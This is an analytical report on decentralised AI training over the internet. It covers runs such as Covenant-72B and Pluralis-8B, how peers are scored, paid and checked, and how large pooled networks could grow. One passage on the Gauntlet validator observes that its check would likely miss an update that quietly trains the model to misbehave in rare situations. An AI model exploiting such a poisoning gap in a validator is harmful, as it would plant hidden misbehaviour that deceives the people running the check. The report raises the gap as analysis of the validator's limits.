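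Peers trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging messages, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues attribute this to SparseLoCo and give bandwidth limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. At those speeds, the exchange would have taken much longer than 70 seconds. Each peer's message was about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload, and downloading up to 19 messages from the others takes up to ten minutes. Peers would then have been computing only about 62 per cent of the time. Either the connections were several times faster or the limits apply to each of a peer's eight GPUs.

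The team capped each round at 20 contributors. The average was 16.9, and at least 70 different contributors took part over the whole run. Participation was lower than planned, so the team had to stretch the training schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run instead of continuing to lower it.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with the two earlier models trained over the internet and with two that other developers had trained in data centres, K2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

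| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
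| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama-2-70B on two. K2 is the fairer comparison, because it is nearly the same size and took only slightly more computation to train. But the models were trained on different text, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Covenant's training ended with a short phase on selected material that included instructions, code and mathematics, which improved its results on harder tests. The scores rule out a large loss of quality from training over the internet, but better data could have offset a moderate one.

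Covenant-72B matched Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, so it was still well behind the best models of 2026. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Scoring and paying strangers

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain divided into subnets that each pay participants in tokens for a different task. As Templar's *checkpoint one* explains, a peer joined by opening an online storage folder and posting its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain. Each peer uploaded its compressed updates to its own folder, which the company Cloudflare hosted, and downloaded the other peers' updates from theirs.

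A program called Gauntlet selected which updates to use. Its validator measured the model's loss on a small batch of text, applied one peer's update and measured the loss again. Peers scored higher when their updates reduced the loss more. This takes much less computation than repeating the peer's training, because the validator only has to run the model on a little text. To reduce the work further, the validator tested only some of the peers in each round and kept a running ranking with a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It also made quick checks on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model was up to date.

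Peers could read one another's updates, so copying was an obvious way to cheat. Gauntlet assigned text to each peer and tested whether the peer's update improved the model more on that text than on other text. If it did not, the peer had probably not done the work, and Gauntlet gave it a negative score. Gauntlet also rescaled updates relative to their median size so that no large update could dominate the average.

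An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them. Some of the rest failed the checks. Others were spares, because the team set the rewards to attract slightly more peers than it needed. These averages don't measure how many people tried to cheat or how many succeeded.

There is no quick way to check that a peer computed a gradient correctly, so Gauntlet tests whether the update is useful. That is enough to stop people from collecting tokens for useless updates. The test would probably miss an update that improved the model on ordinary text but also trained it to misbehave in a rare situation, because a small random batch would seldom include that situation. Everyone also had to trust the validator.

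The team behind this work soon left Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a blog post by a blockchain services company, reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced his departure on 10 April 2026, a month after the company presented the model. He sold about $10 million worth of Bittensor's token, TAO, and accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it centrally. The token's price fell by more than 20 per cent within hours. Because peers were paid in tokens, a dispute between two people could have reduced the value of every peer's rewards in a run.

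Other participants restarted the subnet from Covenant's published code, renamed it Teutonic and promised to start training a trillion-parameter model in May. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, the new rules gave the subnet's entire reward to whoever held the model with the lowest loss, until a challenger did better. Such a contest may produce good models, but each challenger trains alone, so the contest does not pool computing power for one run. By August the subnet had produced a 10-billion-parameter model, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* presents a successor with about 110 billion parameters, all still set to random values.

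### Splitting the model among smaller machines

A pool that requires eight B200s from each peer excludes almost everyone. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting such a server at about $50 an hour. At that price, Covenant's 24.4 active peers would have cost about $29,000 a day. Pipeline parallelism lowers the entry requirement because each machine holds only some of the layers.

In 2025, the company Pluralis tried training a model with 7.5 billion parameters over the internet. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes a public run with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Without compression, sending the data for one sequence of text from one machine to the next would have taken about 5 seconds at 100 Mbps. Pluralis cut this to 0.05 seconds by changing the model's design so that each token could be sent between layers as a much shorter list of numbers without losing information.

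Machines holding the same layers also had to average their gradients, and this often went wrong. Some could average with only a tenth of their partners because the rest had dropped out or joined late. Pluralis let training continue with incomplete averages and corrected the resulting drift by regularly averaging a small part of the parameters. The only check on participants, whether they were running the right code, would not detect every false gradient.

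Pluralis ran a better-documented test from 14 May to 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens with the help of 330 outside machines. No more than about 60 of these took part at once, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The model's loss stayed close to that of a data-centre run that used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how the compression itself affected the loss.

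The outside machines depended heavily on Pluralis. The company ran the first and last parts of the model on its own hardware, kept four of its own machines working on each of the five middle parts, and did all the averaging. If those middle machines had the same kind of GPU as its other machines, outside contributors supplied about 44 per cent of the network's rated computing power.

Few of the contributors' machines can have been ordinary home computers. Pluralis required 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a 200 Mbps download connection, which rules out most gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, so many were presumably professional or rented servers. Demand exceeded the network's capacity but was small compared with that for the older volunteer projects. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and the network admitted 208 of them after a median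 wait of 5.8 hours. A new machine then spent 500 training steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its work counted.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used the same approach for a much larger model. Orion-100B split 100 billion parameters among 16 A100 GPUs and ran three copies, using 48 GPUs in five American data centres. The company rented each GPU separately so that the GPUs had to communicate over the internet, and compressed the data passing between them 64-fold. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of a similar group of GPUs in one place. That figure seems to leave out the pauses for averaging, which took 18 per cent of the time. Including them would lower it to about 53 per cent.

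Macrocosmos stopped the Orion-100B run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. At the same speed, a trillion tokens would have taken more than four years. The run showed that a very large model can be split up and run across the internet, but not that a pool can finish training one.

Cruz argues that Orion is also cheaper to join, since a full set of 16 A100s costs $20 an hour and one participant could supply a single GPU for $1.25. The lower price helps small contributors, but eight B200s have about 3.6 times the rated 16-bit speed of 16 A100s at only 2.5 times the price, so Covenant's more expensive peers provided more computation per dollar.

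Macrocosmos has since tested how quickly strangers can join a training run. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports that 128 untrusted machines joined within minutes in June 2026. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest training run completed over the internet.

### Reinforcement learning on 800 nodes

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is closer in form to SETI@home because most of the work was generating answers, which the nodes could do independently. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part.

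Prime Intellect shifted even more of the work to these nodes by discarding groups in which every answer had scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them. The nodes therefore had to generate more answers for each update. For its next model, INTELLECT-3, the company moved reinforcement learning into a data centre, even though it is the kind of training best suited to a scattered pool.

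### The runs beside the older networks

The table lists each run's total computation and the machines that did it. The Covenant-72B, Consilience and Orion-100B totals use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Total FLOP | Machines at work | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | approved participants |
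| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 135 B200s on average | anyone with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | the company's rented GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 outside machines and 44 of its own | anyone who met the hardware rules |

SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP over two decades with millions of participants. Training Covenant-72B took about four fifths as much computation, with an average of 17 servers contributing. The published settings imply a rate of 157,000 tokens a second, at which the run would take 81 days. That is a sustained rate of about 68 petaFLOP/s, more than four times BOINC's rate in 2026 and about a seventh of Folding@home's three-day peak in native operations. Epoch AI estimated Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025. That is 13 times the rate these settings imply, so the estimate is probably too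 high.

The runs reached these totals by using much faster chips rather than more participants. Each of Covenant's GPUs did about 300 times as much arithmetic per second as Folding@home's estimate for an average volunteer's GPU. The peers' servers rent for $50 an hour and are not household equipment, although BlockEden.xyz describes the peers as miners on home internet connections. Pluralis-8B was closer to volunteer computing and averaged about 9 petaFLOP/s, less than BOINC, even with Pluralis's own machines included.

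Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much computation as training Grok 4. A 100-day run as efficient as Covenant-72B's would need about 1,700 times as much computing power to reach 10^27 FLOP. That would require tens of thousands of peers, unless each contributed many more GPUs.

### The cost of more replicas

Adding copies of the model, called replicas, makes low-communication training less efficient. Between exchanges, each replica learns only from its own text, and the average of many separately trained copies is usually worse than one copy trained on all the text. Epoch AI cites experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025) in which going from one DiLoCo replica to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Eight replicas would therefore need about 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

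Epoch AI's rough extrapolation assumes that each further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. For *R* replicas, the cost is then

1.5^(log *R* ÷ log 8)

This gives a compute penalty of about 1.8 times for Covenant's 20 replicas and 6 times for 10,000. A pool of 10,000 replicas would therefore need 6 × 10^27 FLOP to match a data-centre run of 10^27. But the trend was measured only up to eight replicas, so the estimate for 10,000 extrapolates it more than a thousandfold. The true penalty could be lower, since SparseLoCo had almost none at eight nodes in Sarfi and colleagues' small tests. It could also be higher, because a large pool runs into limits that don't appear with eight replicas.

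Batch size is one constraint on adding peers. Covenant's peers together processed about 6.6 million tokens per inner step, while the formula for the critical batch size gives a limit of about 10 million for a run of that length. With 1,000 peers, each could process only about five short passages per step before the total passed that limit. Thirty steps would then take about half a minute instead of 20 minutes, and the peers would spend nearly all their time exchanging data. However, the formula comes from ordinary training, and low-communication methods may tolerate larger combined batches.

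The amount of data each peer downloads also grows with the number of peers, because each one downloads every other peer's message. With 1,000 peers, each would download about 2 terabytes per round, which would take nearly nine hours at 500 Mbps. A server could add the messages and send out only the total, but this would lose most of the benefit of compression, because peers choose different values to send and the total of 1,000 messages would include nearly every parameter.

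Pipelines can use more machines with fewer replicas, since each replica spans many machines, but they have their own limits. Avraham and colleagues avoided adding machines to the last and slowest part of Pluralis-8B because more copies of that part would have raised the risk that the copies would drift apart. In smaller experiments, training got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the copies completed the averaging. The machines found one another through a directory that they stored and updated among themselves. When outside contributors joined, lookups took nine to ten times as long, although the number of machines had only doubled.

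The runs described here kept at most a few dozen copies of the same parameters in agreement. Sarfi and colleagues tested up to 32 copies, Covenant-72B had 20, and each part of Pluralis-8B had between 8 and about 16. INTELLECT-2's 800 nodes mostly worked independently, and the 1,700 GPUs in Pluralis's earlier run were spread over many parts of the model, with far fewer than 50 in each. Nobody has yet shown how well thousands of copies would learn together, or whether the software coordinating them would keep working.

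## Estimates of how large a pooled AI network could become

Training runs over the internet are still small, so predictions of a frontier-scale pool are based on the older networks. Forecasts of what scattered hardware could do go back more than a decade, and the earliest can now be compared with what happened.

### Anderson's forecasts for volunteer computing

Folding@home and BOINC had each passed one petaFLOP/s when Anderson wrote *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing*, the abstract of a talk. It called volunteers a "plausible near-term path" to one exaFLOP/s, a thousand times as much.

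He put numbers on the idea in the slides for another talk, *Volunteer Computing in the Next Decade* (Anderson, 2012). They start from a poll that asked people whether they would pay $5 a month to help with cancer research, climate prediction or the search for the Higgs boson. About 5 per cent said yes, and 5 per cent of the world's 1.5 billion PCs is 75 million. Anderson then supposed that 50 million hosts might take part within five years, each with a 1 teraFLOP/s processor and a 20 teraFLOP/s GPU:

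50 million × (1 + 20) teraFLOP/s = 1,050 exaFLOP/s

The table compares this with his count from December 2018, a year and a half after the five years were up.

| | Actual, 2012 | Forecast for 2017 | Actual, 2018 | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active devices | 700,000 | 50 million | 700,000 | 71 |
| Average speed per device (gigaFLOP/s) | 17 | 21,000 | 133 | 158 |
| Total (exaFLOP/s) | 0.012 | 1,050 | 0.093 | 11,300 |

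Devices got much faster, as Anderson expected, but their number didn't grow, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same projects. His slides have a question mark after the 50 million, so he was describing a possibility more than making a prediction.

In 2018 Anderson tried again and allowed for machines that are off. His figures for desktop and laptop computers give

2 billion × 3 teraFLOP/s × 5 to 10 per cent × 60 per cent = 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s

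He called this near-term potential and gave no date. Eight years later, BOINC runs at about 15 petaFLOP/s, and Folding@home's website showed about 25 petaFLOP/s in late 2025. Together they provide less than half of the 2018 total. Even Folding@home's three-day peak in 2020 was about half a per cent of the lower estimate.

The take-up rate caused much of the error. Anderson's 5 to 10 per cent is the share of people who join after learning about volunteer computing, but he applied it to every PC in the world. The 700,000 devices in 2018 were about one for every 3,000 PCs.

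He also assumed that everyone who might join would be active at the same time. Yet the 2012 slides give an average active life of about 100 days per host. The number of active hosts is the number joining each day multiplied by that average, so keeping 50 million active would take 500,000 new hosts a day, or more than a tenth of the world's PCs every year. If 75 million hosts had joined at a steady pace over the five years, only about 4 million would have been active at once.

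The peak speed assumed for each GPU made the error even larger. To average 20 teraFLOP/s per GPU in 2017, every host would have needed a card as fast as the RTX 3070, which came out in 2020. In 2012, only 40 per cent of hosts had a usable GPU.

*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) cites SETI@home as an inspiration and argues that, with the right incentives, some subset of the world's 6.5 billion smartphones could match the cloud for training. If the share of smartphones that joined were the same as the share of PCs in volunteer computing by 2018, about 2.3 million would take part. If they delivered 4 per cent of their peak speed, as Anderson's devices did, they would supply about 0.4 exaFLOP/s, roughly as much as 600 H100s in a data centre.

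### Long's comparison of power

Long, the founder of Pluralis, agrees that volunteers cannot supply enough computing. In 2024 he put Folding@home's peak at 1.2 exaFLOP/s and Meta's planned 350,000 H100s at about 350 exaFLOP/s. He is hopeful about paid networks because, by his figures, Bitcoin drew 71 times as much electrical power as Meta's chips would. He also argued that the price of training is secondary, because if larger models are better and most customers choose the best model, a pool can be inefficient as long as it is big enough.

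Gensyn, another company in this business, makes a similar argument in its essay *GPT@home*. It concedes that volunteering limits a network's size because contributors bear all the costs, and that the cluster used for GPT-4 was about three times as fast as Folding@home at its peak. But it claims that paid networks often gather several orders of magnitude more computing power than the largest planned training clusters.

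Both companies would profit if investors and contributors believed this. *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Pluralis had no product at the time and that its investors received a warrant for any cryptocurrency it might launch. CoinFund was one of the two lead investors, and its chief executive later published *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), an optimistic article that describes decentralised networks as a third competitor gaining on the United States and China. These interests are a good reason to check the power comparison, though they don't make it wrong.

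Bitcoin's network likely draws between 14 and 24 gigawatts in late 2026, based on the 1,039 EH/s implied by the difficulty that BTC Mining Markets reported for 27 November. According to the specifications Belov lists, the low end is what the network would draw if every machine were a recent Antminer S21 XP, which uses 13.5 joules per trillion guesses, and the high end is what it would draw if every machine were an older S19K Pro, which uses 23. That range is 11 to 19 times Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts, down from Long's ratio of 71. The comparison is now with a single site, and some companies have several.

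### What a gigawatt costs

The power comparison also ignores the price of the hardware. Epoch AI took its Bitcoin estimate from the mining company IREN, which put the cost of adding one EH/s in November 2024 at about $30 million. At 15 joules per trillion guesses, one EH/s needs 15 megawatts. IREN budgeted $18.9 million for the machines and $750,000 per megawatt for everything else:

$18.9 million + 15 × $0.75 million ≈ $30 million

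A Bitcoin mine costs $2 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a 10-gigawatt AI cluster would need about $150 billion of server racks and $90 billion of buildings, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Its more recent data-centre figures use $38 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware. An AI site therefore costs 12 to 19 times as much per watt as a Bitcoin mine, which almost exactly offsets Bitcoin's lead in power.

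| Measure, late 2026 | Bitcoin network | Colossus 2 | Bitcoin ÷ Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 14 to 24 GW | 1.25 GW | 11 to 19 |
| Cost to build | $31 billion | $47 billion | 0.66 |
| H100s (for Bitcoin, the number a day's revenue would rent) | 540,000 | 1,475,000 equivalents | 0.37 |

The last row is based on miners' revenue of $19.6 million a day and an H100 rental price of $1.50 an hour. The $31 billion estimate is probably too high, because it uses 2024 prices for new machines and because many miners are now losing money.

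Long's and Epoch AI's counts are both correct, but cost better indicates how large a paid AI pool could become, because its members would have to buy GPUs. All the world's Bitcoin miners together have spent about two thirds of what one AI site costs.

The same prices weaken another of Long's arguments, that scattered machines could compete on cost by using cheap power that data centres can't reach, such as gas from landfills. One gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $390 million at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a fifth of the cost of building a Bitcoin mine of that size, so miners go wherever power is cheap. It is only 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of building an AI site, so even free electricity would save little, and keeping the expensive chips busy matters more.

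Capital can also be converted into the size of the training run it would pay for. Epoch AI's example 10-gigawatt cluster has a peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30 per cent of that peak, it completes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 5 × 10^27 per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated that Bitcoin's capital could pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. With the prices and chips of late 2026, $31 billion would buy about 0.8 gigawatts and a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is at least five times the largest known training run, so Long is right that a network that could raise as much money as Bitcoin could afford to train a frontier model.

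Ethereum is a stronger precedent because its miners owned GPUs. Their roughly 20 million cards had a combined peak of 200 to 400 exaFLOP/s in 2022. Long's figure of 350 exaFLOP/s for Meta appears to use Nvidia's doubled ratings, and halving it gives 175. So by 2022, token payments had brought together more raw computing power than Meta planned to own in 2024. AI companies have since moved ahead, and Colossus 2 alone would have about 740 exaFLOP/s at the same halved rate.

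### Folding@home's peak as a training run

Epoch AI's lower reference point is Folding@home's peak speed, sustained for 100 days. The table changes the assumptions behind this figure one at a time, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | ExaFLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Website's peak, as Epoch AI used it | 2.43 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Devices active within three days | 1.01 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
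| Operations the GPUs actually performed | 0.5 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Machines available 60 per cent of the time | 0.3 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Communication losses like those of Pluralis-8B | 0.19 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Machines leave after 100 days on average | 0.19 at the start | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The last row assumes that nobody replaces the machines that leave, so 100 days of training yield as much as 63 days at full strength. It uses Anderson's average lifetime of 100 days for BOINC hosts because nobody seems to have published a daily record of Folding@home's decline. Folding@home could have lost machines faster or slower than this.

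On these assumptions, the largest surge in the history of volunteer computing would have completed a run of about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure and about twice the size of Covenant-72B's training run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025) also warn against translating Folding@home's speed directly into AI training, though they think it shows roughly how much computing power a community could gather.

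A surge today would bring better hardware. If 280,000 volunteers each had an RTX 3070 running at 30 per cent of its rated speed, the same losses would leave about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The low-precision circuits in newer cards could raise this severalfold, bringing it close to Epoch AI's estimate. But most of these cards have too little memory for one layer of a large model, and the calculation leaves out the overhead of combining thousands of separately trained copies.

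A single donor can now give as much computing as that whole surge. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports a plan to run 11 Nvidia racks for about three months and complete 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times the computing used to train Covenant-72B. The racks hold 792 GPUs and cost about $33 million at the $3 million per rack that Epoch AI assumes.

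### How much room there is to grow

Epoch AI concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest pooled training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but its own figures don't support that range. It put the largest active network, Templar, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak was less than three times that, far short of a factor of 30. The range would fit a starting point of about 10^17 FLOP/s, which may describe a smaller network such as Prime Intellect's.

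Epoch AI's figure for Templar is also too high. Covenant-72B's published settings imply about 6.8 × 10^16, and the roughly 160 B200s that Import AI describes could not have reached Epoch AI's figure even at their rated 8-bit peak.

| Reference point | FLOP/s | Multiple of Templar's stated rate | Multiple of the rate its settings imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, website's peak | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.7 | 36 |
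| Folding@home, three-day count | 1.01 × 10^18 | 1.1 | 15 |
| Folding@home, operations performed | 0.5 × 10^18 | 0.6 | 7 |
| AI site costing as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^20 | 330 | 4,400 |

With the lower rate for Templar, Epoch AI's original range is about right, apparently by luck. With the better estimate of Folding@home's speed as well, the lower end falls to about 7. The two ends also rest on very different kinds of evidence. A volunteer network reached the lower end for a few days, while reaching the upper end would take $30 billion of AI hardware, which no pool has ever raised.

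### Whether the growth can last

The largest pooled training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years, or mid-2031. Epoch AI thinks this unlikely because the pools would run out of hardware first. It estimated that pooled runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large and keep growing for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, they would reach that size in only 1.3 to 2.8 years.

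A pooled network would need far more capital than Bitcoin's to catch up with frontier training. If training compute grew fivefold a year for five and a half years from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a frontier run would use about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP. That is more than a thousand times as large as the run that Epoch AI thought Bitcoin's capital could pay for.

The 20-fold rate is a poor guide to future growth because it starts from a very small base, and going from one machine to a hundred is much easier than going from a hundred to ten thousand. Epoch AI counts a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, so the earliest run must have been small enough for one H100 to finish in about 15 minutes.

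Growth in the largest pooled training runs has already slowed. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2024, and Covenant-72B, still the record in December 2026, used eight times as much. That is growth of a little under threefold a year to December 2026, or about fivefold a year if measured only to March 2026, when Covenant AI presented its model. Even the higher rate is no faster than growth at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models of 2025 used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest pooled runs. If GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, the ratio is now about 2,000, and Brukhman's claim that decentralised networks are catching up looks wrong, at least for the size of training runs.

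There have been too few projects to establish a trend, and one large run could change any apparent trend. So far, attempts at a large run have stalled or shrunk. Nous Research turned to smaller runs after Consilience. BlockEden.xyz reported that one subnet planned a trillion-parameter model, but by August that subnet had produced only a 10-billion-parameter model. At Covenant's speed, training a trillion-parameter model on the same 1.1 trillion tokens would take about three years, or less if only some of the parameters were active for each token.

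### Whether owners would lend their idle chips

Enough AI chips exist for a very large pool. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock in December 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents and suggested that a significant fraction might be idle for long periods. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 200,000 H100s, or 1.3 per cent of that stock. If combining 10,000 copies of the model reduces efficiency as much as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests, the run would need six times as many chips, or nearly 8 per cent of the stock.

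A pool has to match the market price even for idle chips, because someone who has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a GPU will try to rent it out. At $1.50 an hour, 200,000 H100s would cost $720 million for 100 days, and six times as many would cost $4.3 billion. A pool might pay less if it used chips only at quiet times, but then the chips would keep dropping out of the run.

Existing marketplaces for renting out spare GPUs have attracted few of them. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, puts io.net's active devices at 2,000 to 7,000 on a typical day, depending on the counting method. A co-founder of Nous Research told Fortune (2025) that the company hoped crypto payments would bring in idle hardware "less as a donation but more as a transaction", but the company planned to start with people who had access to data centres.

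Long points out that data-centre clusters can join a pool, whereas home computers cannot join a company's training run, so a pool could in principle draw on all the world's AI hardware. But the owners of the largest clusters are mostly competing to build their own models, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any method from decentralised training that gives them an advantage. Kryś and colleagues also say that nobody has precisely estimated how much computing consumer GPUs and small data centres could contribute.

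Bitcoin mining shows that spare capacity tends to go to central actors when AI companies want it. By Wu's count, 11 listed mining companies had committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI by the end of 2025, more than twice the power of Colossus 2's computing hardware. Filling that capacity with AI servers would cost about $100 billion at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, more than three times the value of all Bitcoin mining equipment. The money comes from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which use the sites as ordinary data centres. Token payments still helped to finance much of the power supply that AI now uses.

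### Whether a model could pay its contributors

Bitcoin pays miners in coins they can sell the same day. Long would instead pay people who supply hardware in shares of a model, issued as credentials that let the holder use the model or sell access to it. People would then supply hardware only for models they expected to be valuable, and those who could compute most cheaply would earn the most.

The credentials have value only if nobody can copy the model. A copy running in one data centre would be cheaper to operate than the original spread across the network, so customers would switch to the copy. Long therefore wants to divide the model among participants so that stealing it would take more computing than training it again. When he wrote in December 2024, no system met even his basic technical requirements for a model of 100 billion parameters, though he saw no theoretical barrier. Developers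 who let anyone download their models, as Covenant-72B's do, cannot pay contributors with such credentials.

Timing is another difficulty, because a share in a model earns nothing until training is finished, and by then competitors may have a better model. Long suggests that a network could start with small models for narrow uses and grow from there. That may work technically, but customers who need a small model can already choose among many free ones.

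In the meantime, networks pay suppliers with newly issued tokens. Wu found that Chutes, the leading subnet on Bittensor, gives suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. Wu also notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google subsidised their cloud services before these became profitable. Those companies used money from their other businesses, whereas a token network depends on people continuing to buy its token. It is also unclear whether customers would save money in the end. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds promising results mainly for models with a few billion parameters and calls for standard comparisons of the costs of centralised and decentralised training.

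Wu puts Bittensor's revenue across all its subnets at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026. If the network could spend all of that on one training run, it could rent about 13,000 H100s for 90 days at $1.50 an hour and complete 6 × 10^25 FLOP before any losses from pooling. That would be more than 100 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and over half of the 10^26 FLOP at the lower end of the late-2026 frontier. But the revenue also has to cover the cost of the services that earned it, and nearly all of the rented hardware would be in data centres.
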